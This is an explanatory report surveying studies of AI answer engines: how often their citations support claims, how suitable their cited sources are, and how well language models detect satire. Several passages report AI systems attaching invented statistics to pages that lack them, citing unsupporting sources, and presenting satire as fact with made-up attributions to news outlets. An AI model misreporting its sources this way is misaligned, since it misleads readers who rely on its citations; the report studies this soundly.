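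DeepTRACE's individual figures call for some caution. It gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. It also judges each source alone, so if two pages support a statement only when combined, it counts both citations as wrong.

DeepTRACE includes one measure that bears on disputes. It checks whether answers to 168 debate questions include statements on both sides. An answer can be one-sided even if every citation in it is accurate. Among the deep-research agents, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for Copilot.

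The largest study of claim support in a single product is *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The researchers entered 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims, and had xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast check each claim against the cited pages. Grok found 11.0% of the claims unsupported.

Most of those claims, 7.0% of all claims, made a point that no cited page mentioned. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, as when an overview said the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon and its source said the spacecraft would only loop around it. In the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other, for example on whether a film came out in 2023 or 2024. That category misses disputes like the one over the fortress's date, where the other side is on pages the answer does not cite.

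The 11.0% could understate how often citations fail to support their claims, because Xu and colleagues checked each claim against all the pages the overview cited, rather than just the one cited for that claim. The same rule gave the lighthouse answer 83%. Also, an average overview contains about 13 claims, so many overviews can have at least one unsupported claim even when the rate per claim is low. Only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim.

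The figure could also be too high, because the researchers didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, which made up 14.2% of the references. If those pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Pages that change cause a similar problem. Fewer than half the claims in the climate category had support, mostly because weather pages had changed before the researchers saved them, often hours or days later. In health, 94.8% of claims had support.

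Their judge agreed with human annotators on 98 of 100 claims. However, the annotators worked from the pages the judge had matched to each claim, so this check may miss cases where the judge overlooked a relevant page. The step that split answers into claims missed 273 facts in a sample of 100 overviews, and nobody checked those facts.

The abstract also describes source quality and claim support as "largely independent", but the paper reports no statistic comparing them. The audit by Seo and colleagues is better evidence on that point because it graded both for the same citations.

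### Do more searches help?

Citations in long reports are less reliable than the best of these results might suggest. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting firm PwC, tested 14 models as deep-research agents writing cited reports. It checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether the page supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the models. Pages supported the facts much less often, from 24.4% of the time for an open model listed as OSS-120B to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.4 at 47.7%.

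More searching made this worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who clicked on a few and skimmed them would have noticed little difference.

One scoring rule may exaggerate the problem. If a paragraph's only citation is at the end, the software applies it to every earlier sentence as well. If the citation was meant only for the last sentence, the model would lose marks on the others.

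Compared with those from 2023, these results are mixed. Liu and colleagues found that about half of sentences lacked full support, compared with 11.0% of claims in AI Overviews in 2026. Some of the improvement is probably real, but some comes from counting claims instead of sentences and pooling the cited pages. The accuracy of individual citations shows less clear progress. It averaged 74.5% in 2023, and the best deep-research agents reached 79.1% in DeepTRACE and 76.8% in the PwC test. Those agents were writing longer reports on different questions, and all of them are older than the leading models of December 2026. The Tow Center tested a different task, tracing quotations, and none of these figures shows whether AI search tools have improved at it.

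### Where the support gets lost

A low recall score can mean that the system invented a claim, or that it found the claim on a good page and lost the citation. Hirsch and colleagues separated these cases in three leading open-source deep-research systems, in which several AI agents pass notes to one another before an "orchestrator" assembles the report. They used the pages the systems had saved while working, which avoids relying on live pages that may have changed or may block automated visitors.

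Citation recall on 20 research tasks was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were invented or unsupported content, and most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's own internal notes instead of web pages. In TrajectoryKit, which used a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were invented or unsupported content, often a precise statistic attached to a page that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit was still competitive with MS-Agent on a standard measure of report quality.

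Agents that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, so Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of other agents' notes. In a separate test, they added an instruction not to use information without a citation. On 50 tasks, each change raised recall from 64.5% to about 70% with no loss of quality. The standard errors were between three and four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

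## How often do answer engines cite unsuitable sources?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, about 1% to 27% of citations led to poor sources. These figures are hard to compare directly because the researchers defined a poor source differently and asked different kinds of questions.

### How CiteTrace grades a source

The largest of these studies is CiteTrace, a dataset that Seo and colleagues published in May 2026. They took 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with 400 from each of 28 communities. They chose subjects such as medicine, law and home improvement, where good answers take expertise, businesses have a reason to influence them, and people act on what they read. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they sent the title of each question to ten models from five companies, without specifying what kinds of sources to use. The 112,000 responses contained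 about 1.27 million citations. The researchers retrieved the pages for 63% of them, discarded fragments such as lines of code, and graded the remaining 761,495.

The suitability scores come from a grid of subjects and types of publisher, into which GPT-4o-mini sorted each cited page. These are four of its ten rows:

| Subject of the page | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
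|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Programming and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

A score of 1 or 2 counts as unsuitable. Forums get the top score for programming, where developers test each other's solutions, and the bottom score for medicine.

The grid uses the subject of the cited page, not the subject of the question. For example, a blog post about tick bites scores 1 as a medical page even if the user asked for entertaining stories about camping. The score therefore measures whether a type of publisher is generally good enough for a subject, which is only part of suitability.

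A second grid scores how well a page's purpose matches what the user wants. An opinion piece scores 5 if the user wants opinions and 1 if the user wants a single fact. A promotional page scores 1 for a fact but 3 for a comparison of products, because a list of features can help. This grid comes close to testing genre, but its six purposes (promoting, informing, instructing, reporting, discussing and giving an opinion) don't include joking, so GPT-4o-mini would have had to assign a satirical article one of those six.

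In total, 27.1% of citations were to unsuitable sources and 5.1% were to pages whose purpose didn't fit the question. In another test, which compared the answer's text with the cited page, 30.6% of citations were unfaithful, meaning the page didn't contain the claim or only mentioned something related. Some citations failed both tests, and the published figures imply that about 53% failed at least one.

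The 27.1% figure depends heavily on the researchers' decision to count suitability scores of 1 and 2 as unsuitable. Counting only the 1s would cut the rate to 5.6%, and including the 3s would raise it to about 60%. The unsuitable share was 38.3% in medicine, law and finance and 21.1% elsewhere, partly because the grid gives no type of source a score below 3 on everyday topics.

The 5.1% figure for mismatched purpose is probably too low. Company pages made up 21.1% of citations, yet GPT-4o-mini classified only 2.5% of all cited pages as promotional. For example, it classified a fitness app's blog post about exercising after giving blood as informative. Companies often publish useful advice to attract customers, and a test that sorts pages by apparent purpose will often miss that motive.

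### GPT-5 and Claude Haiku had opposite weaknesses

GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources less often than Claude Haiku 4.5 (8.0% of citations versus 30.1%), but a larger share of its citations were unfaithful (42.3% versus 12.3%). It also cited official bodies more often (41.8% versus 12.8%) and blogs and social media less often (5.3% versus 31.8%).

The fitness app's post was one of Haiku's sources. The text that Seo and colleagues graded matched the post almost word for word, so it scored 5 for faithfulness, but the post scored 1 for suitability because it was a medical blog. They also give an example of the opposite failure. In an answer about whether 99% of people infected with Covid-19 had no significant illness, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% did not die and cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The source scored 5 for suitability, but the citation scored 1 for faithfulness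 because the 99.4% figure doesn't appear on the page.

That second verdict looks too harsh. The page estimates 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, or about 0.6%, so GPT-5's figure follows from it. The figure would pass the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues, which allows such inferences. If GPT-4o-mini often treated the results of simple arithmetic as invented, GPT-5's true unfaithful rate is lower than 42.3%, although we can't tell how much lower from one example.

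Claude's rate may be too low for a different reason. Seo and colleagues list a field called "cited_text" as the text they graded for Claude. According to Anthropic's documentation, that field contains an extract from the cited page, not the sentence Claude wrote. If they graded the extract, they were comparing the page with itself, which would also explain why the text about giving blood matched its source so closely. The 12.3% would then be a poor measure of how accurately Claude reports its sources. The suitability scores would not be affected, because they depend only on the page.

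### Do faithful models choose worse sources?

Seo and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off, in which models that represent their sources faithfully tend to pick unsuitable ones, and the reverse. Their results by company are:

| Company | Unfaithful citations | Unsuitable sources |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9% | 31.3% |
| Perplexity | 28.2% | 30.5% |
| Google | 31.9% | 31.4% |
| xAI | 41.6% | 24.7% |
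| OpenAI | 43.8% | 11.7% |

The evidence for a trade-off is weak. Models from the same company have similar scores, probably because they share a search system, so the ten models amount to little more than five independent cases. Anthropic, Perplexity and Google have almost the same share of unsuitable sources, even though their unfaithful rates range from 13% to 32%. The pattern therefore depends on xAI and especially OpenAI.

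Comparisons between models from the same company also suggest that faithfulness to sources needn't come at the expense of choosing suitable ones. GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini on both measures. Perplexity's reasoning model had an unfaithful rate of 18.0%, against 34.1% for its standard model, and its share of unsuitable sources was only 1.5 percentage points higher.

The published figures imply that about 6.6% of citations were both unfaithful and unsuitable, compared with the 8.3% expected if the two failures were unrelated. Answers misreported unsuitable sources slightly less often than suitable ones, but the difference is too small to suggest that companies must choose between citing suitable sources and reporting them accurately.

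Missing pages make all these rates less certain. The researchers couldn't retrieve 68% of the addresses on forums and question-and-answer sites, mostly because the sites block automated visitors. They argue that the true share of unsuitable sources must be higher than 27.1%, because forums score badly on medicine and law. But forums get the top score on programming, and about a quarter of the failed addresses led to PDFs and office documents. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the missing PDFs were often research papers or official documents, whose absence makes the unsuitable share look larger. GPT-5 cited PDFs more often than any other model, so its sources may be even better than its score suggests.

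### How many answers contain a poor citation

The CiteTrace paper says in its abstract that up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation, but twice gives the figure as 90% in its body. The detailed results support 96% as the maximum. Grok 4.1 Fast in reasoning mode had the highest rate, with 96.1% of its answers containing at least one citation that failed one of the three tests. The lowest rate was 71.3%, for Claude Haiku 4.5. These are shares of each model's answers, not of users, and they include unfaithful citations as well as unsuitable sources.

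The share of answers with at least one unsuitable source ranged from 21.9% for GPT-5 to 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This share depends strongly on the number of citations. Sonnet and Haiku had nearly the same rate of unsuitable sources per citation, but Sonnet averaged 12.7 graded citations per answer and Haiku averaged 5.3. Only 51.8% of Haiku's answers had an unsuitable source. A company could therefore lower its share by showing fewer links, without choosing better sources. The measure also doesn't account for whether a suitable source supports the same sentence as the unsuitable one.

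### Rating whole websites

Other researchers have used existing ratings of websites. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four chat assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. The claims covered health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. The researchers wrote some prompts as a user who wanted to check the claim and others as a user who believed it. They rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers about 8,000 domains, and excluded sites without a rating.

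| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Sources per chat | Chats citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

Sources that fell into neither category had middling ratings, so GPT-5's low share of credible sources mostly reflects mediocre sites rather than terrible ones. Perplexity does better in the last column partly because it cites fewer sources per chat.

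Non-credible sources were most common in answers about the war in Ukraine, where they made up 4.6% of GPT-4o's rated sources. The four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources on the war, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. Some of those citations may have been useful, since an answer that debunks a claim might link to the page that spread it. The rate includes such links along with those that present propaganda as evidence.

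When GPT-5 used its thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% without it. The difference appeared in all five subject areas. Judging by the overall average, only about a tenth of the chats used thinking, so the two groups may have contained different questions.

Xu and colleagues compared the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews with the ordinary results for the same searches. They used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1 and Facebook about 0.41. The AI Overviews' sources averaged 0.732, while the links on the whole first page of results averaged 0.611. Social media and other sites with little editorial control made up 14.2% of the AI Overviews' sources and 49.9% of the first-page links.

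That comparison weights every link on the page equally, though people are more likely to read the top one. When Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with only the first link, the first link scored higher, at 0.777 against 0.740. The top three links also scored slightly higher than the AI Overviews' sources. So AI Overviews drew on better sites than the full page of results, but someone who opened the first result would have done at least as well on average.

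These averages leave out many sources, as only 60.4% of the AI Overviews' references had a score. Most of the others were on social media or brands' own sites. Two alternative rating systems also gave higher scores to the AI Overviews' sources than to the full first page, but a third showed no significant difference. The searches were for trending topics, and about half of them concerned sport, so the results may not apply to questions about a drug or a tax return.

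### Grading individual pages

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded individual pages instead of websites. It put 100 questions to 12 systems (eight language models, Google Search and three AI search tools) and collected 3,996 sources. A language model then scored each page from 1 to 5 on three qualities of its content (relevance, factual accuracy and objectivity) and five of the page itself (freshness, clear ownership, an accountable author, the site's reputation and a clear layout).

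GPT-5 had the best overall score on SourceBench and ranked first on six of the eight qualities. Perplexity's Sonar Pro was among the three lowest overall and had the lowest score for objectivity, 3.62 against GPT-5's 4.55. SourceBench reports average scores, so it doesn't show what share of sources were unsuitable. An overall score can also hide doubtful claims, since a page still gets credit for a clear layout and a recent date.

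The researchers both tuned and checked their automatic grader using only 45 pages, which two graduate students had graded by hand. Its average error was 0.37 points for factual accuracy and 0.91 for freshness, which is large compared with many of the differences between systems. One of the researchers is also affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third overall.

In a separate experiment with DeepSeek's models, a model without reasoning but with a good search tool did better than a reasoning model with a worse one. CiteTrace similarly found that the company matters more than the individual model. Both results suggest that improving search may do more for source quality than improving the model that writes the answer.

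### What human reviewers objected to

People who read a cited page can tell whether it is a newspaper's reporting or opinion, which a rating of the whole website doesn't show. Einarsson and colleagues tested the Icelandic public service before its launch, as the country prepared for a referendum on 29 August 2026 about resuming talks to join the European Union. Gemini answered each of 287 questions twice, once from an archive of editor-approved articles and once from the open web. The five expert reviewers were social science students with a background in European affairs.

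The reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they examined, or 35%. Those answers cited 1,088 sources, and the reviewers flagged about 10% of them, 87 as untrustworthy and 23 as irrelevant. Their most common complaints were that the source was partisan, that it was an opinion piece, and that the answer cited a second-hand report when the original was available.

Most of the public considers the Icelandic news site Vísir politically independent. It also publishes opinion pieces by members of the public in a separate section, and the only Vísir pages that reviewers marked as untrustworthy came from that section. A single rating for the whole site, regardless of genre, would have either hidden this problem or been unfair to the site's news reporting.

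Answers with flagged sources didn't read noticeably worse than the others. Reviewers said that 73% of them read well in Icelandic, compared with 83% of answers without flags, and that 90% answered the question, compared with 93%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. But when reviewers judged each answer as a whole, they considered 47% of those with flagged sources publishable after minor edits, compared with 81% of the rest.

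These flags are individual opinions. Two reviewers independently flagged a source on only six answers, so the study can't show how often experts would agree. The reviewers could also see whether an answer came from the archive or the web.

The prompt for the web answers already told Gemini to prefer reputable sources, avoid blogs and opinion columns, and favour a list of trusted domains. The researchers ran the questions again with and without the part of the prompt that contained the list. The share of citations that went to listed domains was 21% with it and 12% without it. The test measured only whether Gemini followed the list, so it doesn't show whether the sources got better.

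Restricting the system to the approved archive gave more control but left many questions unanswered. Reviewers said that 48.5% of the archive answers addressed the question, compared with 91.5% of the web answers. The archive dated from 2011 to 2013, and Gemini usually indicated when the information was missing. When the archive covered a question, reviewers considered the answer publishable more often than they did a web answer.

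*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a larger review that journalists carried out for the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put a common set of 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and journalists assessed 2,709 answers. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other assistants each had them in less than 25%.

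The journalists judged whether the source supported the answer's claims, and they also counted answers that gave no source, so the 31% is not a rate of unsuitable sources. The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, so the study provides little evidence about which sources the assistants would have chosen themselves.

The study also assessed answers on the question "Is the response clear about what is someone's opinion and what is fact?" An answer that cites an excellent newspaper can still fail this test, for example by repeating a columnist's view as though the newspaper had established it as fact. According to EBU, the assistants struggled with questions that required this distinction. 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the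 2026 World Cup.

In one case, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment and named Radio France as the source, but didn't say that the segment was satire. The link beside the claim led to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper.

In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. Companies have since replaced all the models that produced these answers.

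### Why the rates differ

GPT-5 had the best sources in CiteTrace and SourceBench but the lowest share of credible sources in the study by Vykopal and colleagues. Perplexity had the highest share in that study but ranked near the bottom in SourceBench, and 30.5% of its sources in CiteTrace were unsuitable.

The two studies' results differ partly because they counted different sources. Vykopal and colleagues left out sites without a rating, which probably removed many small blogs and company sites. In CiteTrace, blogs, social media and company pages made up half of all citations and received most of the low scores in its grid. An assistant that cites many obscure blogs could therefore score poorly in CiteTrace without those blogs lowering its score in Vykopal and colleagues' study.

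The questions also differed. Vykopal and colleagues used claims that fact-checkers had already examined, so good sources existed for every claim. Fact-checking sites supplied 35.3% of Perplexity's citations. For a Stack Exchange question about how to fix a bicycle, the only sources available may be forums, blogs and shops.

The two studies also tested GPT-5 in different forms. Vykopal and colleagues used the ChatGPT website, apparently without reasoning in most chats, whereas Seo and colleagues used OpenAI's developer interface. With reasoning, GPT-5's share of credible sources was close to Perplexity's. Seo and colleagues found that reasoning made little difference to which sources models chose, but they tested this only on models from xAI and Perplexity. Reasoning may matter more for OpenAI's models, which can search repeatedly and open pages as they reason.

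Small changes in how a system runs can affect which sources it cites. The Icelandic service never cited RÚV, the national broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source, in its 287 web answers. In the prompt test, the same model answered the same questions with the same search tool and cited RÚV 50 times with the list of trusted domains and 50 times without it. The main differences were that the test ran a few days apart from the original answers and its prompt specified a structured format for citations.

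## Can language models recognise satire and jokes?

Leading models of 2026 can explain a satirical article almost perfectly when they know it is satire. They are much worse at identifying satire from single sentences without context. An answer engine is somewhere in between, because it usually sees a page's address and headline, but nobody asks it whether the page is a joke.

### What marks a text as satire

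Readers can recognise a satirical news story by its publisher, a disclaimer, an absurd premise, or knowledge they share with the writer about the people and events it mocks. Satirical news is also typically deadpan, since much of the humour comes from telling a ridiculous story seriously. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) quotes a headline from The Onion, "Father spends joyful afternoon throwing son around backyard". Replacing "son" with "ball" would make the headline ordinary.

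These clues don't all survive when a system cuts a passage from its page or another site copies the text:

| Clue | In a passage cut from the page | In a copy on another site |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Remains in the address, which helps if the model knows the site | Usually lost |
| Disclaimer | Lost unless it is in that passage | Lost unless the copier includes it |
| Absurd premise | Depends on the passage | Remains |
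| Deadpan news style | Remains | Remains |
| Shared context | Was never on the page | Was never on the page |

The deadpan style is the only clue on the page that reliably remains after both, and on its own it makes a joke look like news. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier research found satirical cues often appear only in certain paragraphs, so a short passage may not include the absurdity.

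### How the early detectors worked

Burfoot and Baldwin built an early satire detector in 2009, using about 4,000 articles. It was a classifier, a program that learns from examples people have already sorted and then sorts new ones. It sorted articles by their word choice and by whether their content was plausible. A later system by Rubin and colleagues reached an F-score of about 0.87, according to *WISE* (2025). An F-score combines the share of flagged articles that are satire with the share of satire that the system flags, and a perfect score is 1.

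Zhang and colleagues used the fact that a language model assigns a probability p to each next word. They trained one small model on true news and another on satire, and gave every sentence a "surprise score" from each:

surprise score = average of −log p(word | the words before it)

A lower score means a sentence is more like the text a model represents. A true sentence about the timing of evidence scored 3.46 with the news model and 4.55 with the satire model, so it looked more like news. A satirical sentence about a man whose job is raking the ocean waves flat scored 6.59 with the news model and 6.48 with the satire model, so it looked slightly more like satire. A classifier then sorted whole articles using the number of sentences and the mean, median, variance and range of each model's scores.

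The satire used for training came from The Onion and The Spoof, and the satire in the final test came from other sites, including The Beaverton, whose time-zone joke Google and Meta repeated five years later. The classifier was right about 96.8% of the test articles, but 90% of the test articles were true news, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored 90%. The published figures imply that the classifier caught about 76% of the satirical articles and wrongly flagged about 0.9% of the true ones.

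The method was less reliable for single sentences. One satirical sentence described a man who learns about the German magazine Der Spiegel from a celebrity news programme. The sentence had a lower surprise score with the news model than with the satire model, as a true sentence would. An answer engine that retrieves only a short passage may have the same problem.

### Learning the publisher's style instead of the joke

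Datasets like this one label articles by publisher, so everything from The Onion counts as satire and everything from CNN counts as true. A classifier can then do well by learning The Onion's usual article length or favourite phrases, without learning anything about jokes. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing headlines, dates and authors' names and by testing on different sites. Adding sentence count as a feature still raised their F-score from 0.875 to 0.902, and length may reflect a publisher's habits more than its humour.

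According to *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026), McHardy and colleagues found in 2019 that some satire classifiers relied on clues to the publisher. They addressed this with adversarial training, in which a second program tries to guess the publisher from the classifier's internal representation of the text. Training penalises the classifier when the guess succeeds, so the classifier has to rely more on the content.

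Labelling by publisher is especially misleading for April Fools' stories. A prank in an ordinary newspaper would be labelled as true news in the training data, so the classifier would learn to classify as true the kind of page that caused the Cwmbran roundabouts error. A publication date of 1 April would be a useful clue, but copies of the story may carry a later date.

### Asking a general model

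Researchers can describe the task to a general language model in a prompt instead of training a classifier. Smădu and colleagues did this in October 2026 with Romanian sentences that people had individually marked as satirical or factual. The dataset replaces the names of people, places and organisations with generic tags, so that models can't simply learn whom satirists like to mock. Their measure averages the F-scores for satirical and factual sentences, and random guessing would score about 50%.

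GPT-5 mini scored 71.3%, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scored 70.2% and GPT-6 Luna scored 68.1%. Further training on labelled sentences raised Gemma's score to 78.3%.

The researchers tested larger OpenAI models only on a harder set, made by replacing some of the Romanian words with English, German, French or Italian ones. GPT-5 scored 61.1%, GPT-6.1 Sol 59.1%, GPT-6 Astra 58.3% and GPT-6 Sol 55.0%. The newer models did no better than GPT-5, but the 391 test items came from at most 50 original sentences, so a difference of a few points means little.

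These scores suggest that even very capable models depend heavily on context to recognise satire. They don't show how often GPT-6 Astra would mistake an Onion article for news, because the test gave the models no headline, web address or surrounding text and used an artificial mixture of languages.

### Explaining a joke already known to be a joke

The best models understand satire well when they have the whole article. For *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) collected 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. They asked models what real event, person or habit each article mocked and how the joke worked. These questions presupposed that the articles were satire, so they didn't test whether a model would have noticed.

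Gemini 3 Flash graded the models' answers from 1 to 5. On 100 satirical Betoota articles, GPT-5.6 Sol with a simple prompt averaged 4.48 for identifying the target and 4.98 for explaining the joke. Four small open models averaged between 1.68 and 2.03 for identifying the target. They often repeated an article's invented characters and events as fact instead of naming what it mocked. Labelling an article "satire" may therefore not be enough to stop a weak model from treating its contents as real.

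The small models improved when the prompt had them identify, in separate steps, what the narrator claims, what the author really means and how the gap between the two creates the humour. Llama 3.1 8B's explanation score on Betoota articles rose from 2.83 to 3.57. The prompt also used terms from literary theory, but the same steps usually worked better without them.

When grading, Gemini had no reference material to check claims about Australian politics or recent events. The three people who checked a sample of its grades agreed only weakly with one another about how good the explanations were.

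### Asking satirical questions straight

A more realistic test is to ask a question based on a joke without mentioning the joke. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, does this with 876 prompts in English, French and Spanish. The prompts draw on satirical sites, including The Onion and France's Le Gorafi, and on ironic or misleading forum posts. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote, and their verdicts matched a human reviewer's on 94.9% of a sample.

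If a question has a made-up premise, such as that a dog was once president of the United States, the model passes if it rejects the premise, says it knows of no such event, or plays along while making clear that it's a joke. If the question is sensible and only the satirical answer is absurd, the model passes unless it gives that answer as fact. For example, the satirical answer to a question about the second leading cause of death in the US is yoga. A model that gave some other wrong cause would still pass, so a high score doesn't show that a model's answers are accurate, only that it rarely presents satire as fact.

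In one failure, the model was asked which country would send elite units to protect French institutions if the far-right party Rassemblement National won the elections. It answered that Italy would send its Carabinieri under a secret agreement, and credited Le Monde and other news outlets with reporting this.

Giskard's *Phare LLM Benchmark* (2025) gives each model a score that averages its satire test with tests of factual questions, debunking and the use of software tools, so the score is only a rough guide to how the model handles satire. In July 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 91.7%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 89.9%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 85.6% and Llama 3.1 405B 76.8%, and Gemma 3 27B came last with 69.5%.

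In the satire test, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse when the prompt asked for a short answer, and the largest drop was 20%. The 11 included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and all three Claude models. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that a model needs more words to correct a false premise than to go along with it. This matters for answer engines because they often aim to give a short answer at the top of a page.

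Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) reports that newer models were little or no better than older ones at avoiding hallucinations, which are made-up or false statements. This held from GPT-4o to GPT-5, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. Models that reason before answering were better at debunking false claims put to them directly, but had no significant advantage when the question assumed the claim was true.

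Phare tests the answers models generate from memory. An answer engine may do better if its search finds reliable pages, or worse if the results include the satirical article.

### Sarcasm among retrieved passages

Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional RAG LLMs*, came closer to an answer engine's situation by putting sarcastic text among retrieved passages. They took factual questions, retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each, and used language models to rewrite passages sarcastically. In one version every passage was sarcastic but still true. In another, some sarcastic passages contained false facts and came just before correct ones. These are the percentages of questions that four models answered correctly:

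| Model | Original passages | All sarcastic, all true | Some sarcastic and false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.6 | 45.4 | 41.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.9 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| Mistral 8B | 46.3 | 46.3 | 40.4 |
| Mistral Large | 46.4 | 47.0 | 43.9 |

Sarcasm alone made little difference, but the false passages lowered every model's score by between 2.5 and 5.9 percentage points. Reichman and colleagues then told the models to consider the tone of the text and correctly labelled each passage as sarcastic or not. With false passages present, this raised Llama 2 7B's score by 6.8 points and the Mistral models' by about half a point, but lowered Llama 2 70B's by 2.3.

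In a follow-up, *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) tested whether the sarcastic tone had worked as a warning by training a model to rewrite sarcastic passages neutrally. When the passages were true, this raised accuracy by 2.8 points on average. When some were false, average accuracy changed by less than half a point, so the models reading the passages had apparently made little use of the tone as a warning. Neutral rewriting may suit an irritable but accurate product review, but it would remove one of the few clues that a forum post is a joke.

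Real forum sarcasm is often harder to spot than these rewritten encyclopedia passages. Suppose someone asks how to get rid of weeds and another user replies, "Salt the whole lawn and you'll never see a weed again." The reply is more or less true, because salt would kill everything, including the grass. The rest of the thread would probably make the joke obvious, but a system that retrieves only the reply would miss it, as happened with the glue advice.

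The models Reichman and colleagues used are several generations old, and current ones may handle sarcastic passages much better. But in their 2026 tests, Smădu and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both told the models to think about satire, whereas someone asking about time zones in Nova Scotia gives no such hint. ChatGPT recognised the hot-dog claim as a possible joke only when pressed.

### True stories that look like jokes

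A more sensitive satire detector will also flag more true stories. Li, Levi and colleagues (2020), in *A Multi-Modal Method for Satire Detection using Textual and Visual Cues*, examined the mistakes of a detector that used both text and images. It labelled a bizarre but true story as satire. It also mislabelled a Politico article headlined "Tammy Duckworth bursts into VP contention", possibly because it interpreted "bursts" literally.

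Prompted models also mistake factual text for satire. In the Romanian test, Gemma 3 27B labelled 76.3% of factual sentences satirical, and 97.9% after the researchers replaced half the words with translations. GPT-5 mini mislabelled 26% to 30% of factual sentences. Its error rate would presumably be lower with whole articles from known publishers.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters because satire is rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 pages that an answer engine retrieves is satirical. If the engine checked 100,000 pages with the error rates of Zhang and colleagues' classifier, it would catch 76 of the 100 satirical pages and wrongly flag about 900 true ones. If it left out every flagged page, it would lose about 12 true pages for each satirical page it caught. Some of those true pages might be the only reports of something strange but important, such as a zoo animal's escape.

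Naming the publisher in the answer is less risky than leaving the page out or calling it satire. "According to The Beaverton" is accurate whether or not the article is a joke, but only readers who know that The Beaverton publishes satire will take it as a warning.

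## How can a system estimate a source's reliability?

An answer engine could estimate how often each source is right, instead of leaving readers to judge a publisher by its name. It could then choose better pages and decide which to believe when they disagree. The estimate could come from people who rate websites, from software that compares facts across the web, from questions put to each source separately, or from the similarity between the documents the engine retrieves.

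### How much should one good source count?

Suppose someone asks whether a mountain road stays open all winter. The highway authority, which is right about such things 95% of the time, says yes. Three forum posts say no, and people who post there are right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote would give the answer no, by three to one.

If the four sources reached their conclusions independently, and yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand, probability theory gives each source a weight equal to its log-odds:

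weight = ln(A ÷ (1 − A))

A source with accuracy A has a weight of ln(A ÷ (1 − A)). The authority, which says yes, has an accuracy of 0.95 and so a weight of 2.94. Each of the three posts that say no has an accuracy of 0.6 and a weight of 0.405, for a total of 1.22. The difference is 1.73, which makes the probability of yes 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.73), or about 0.85.

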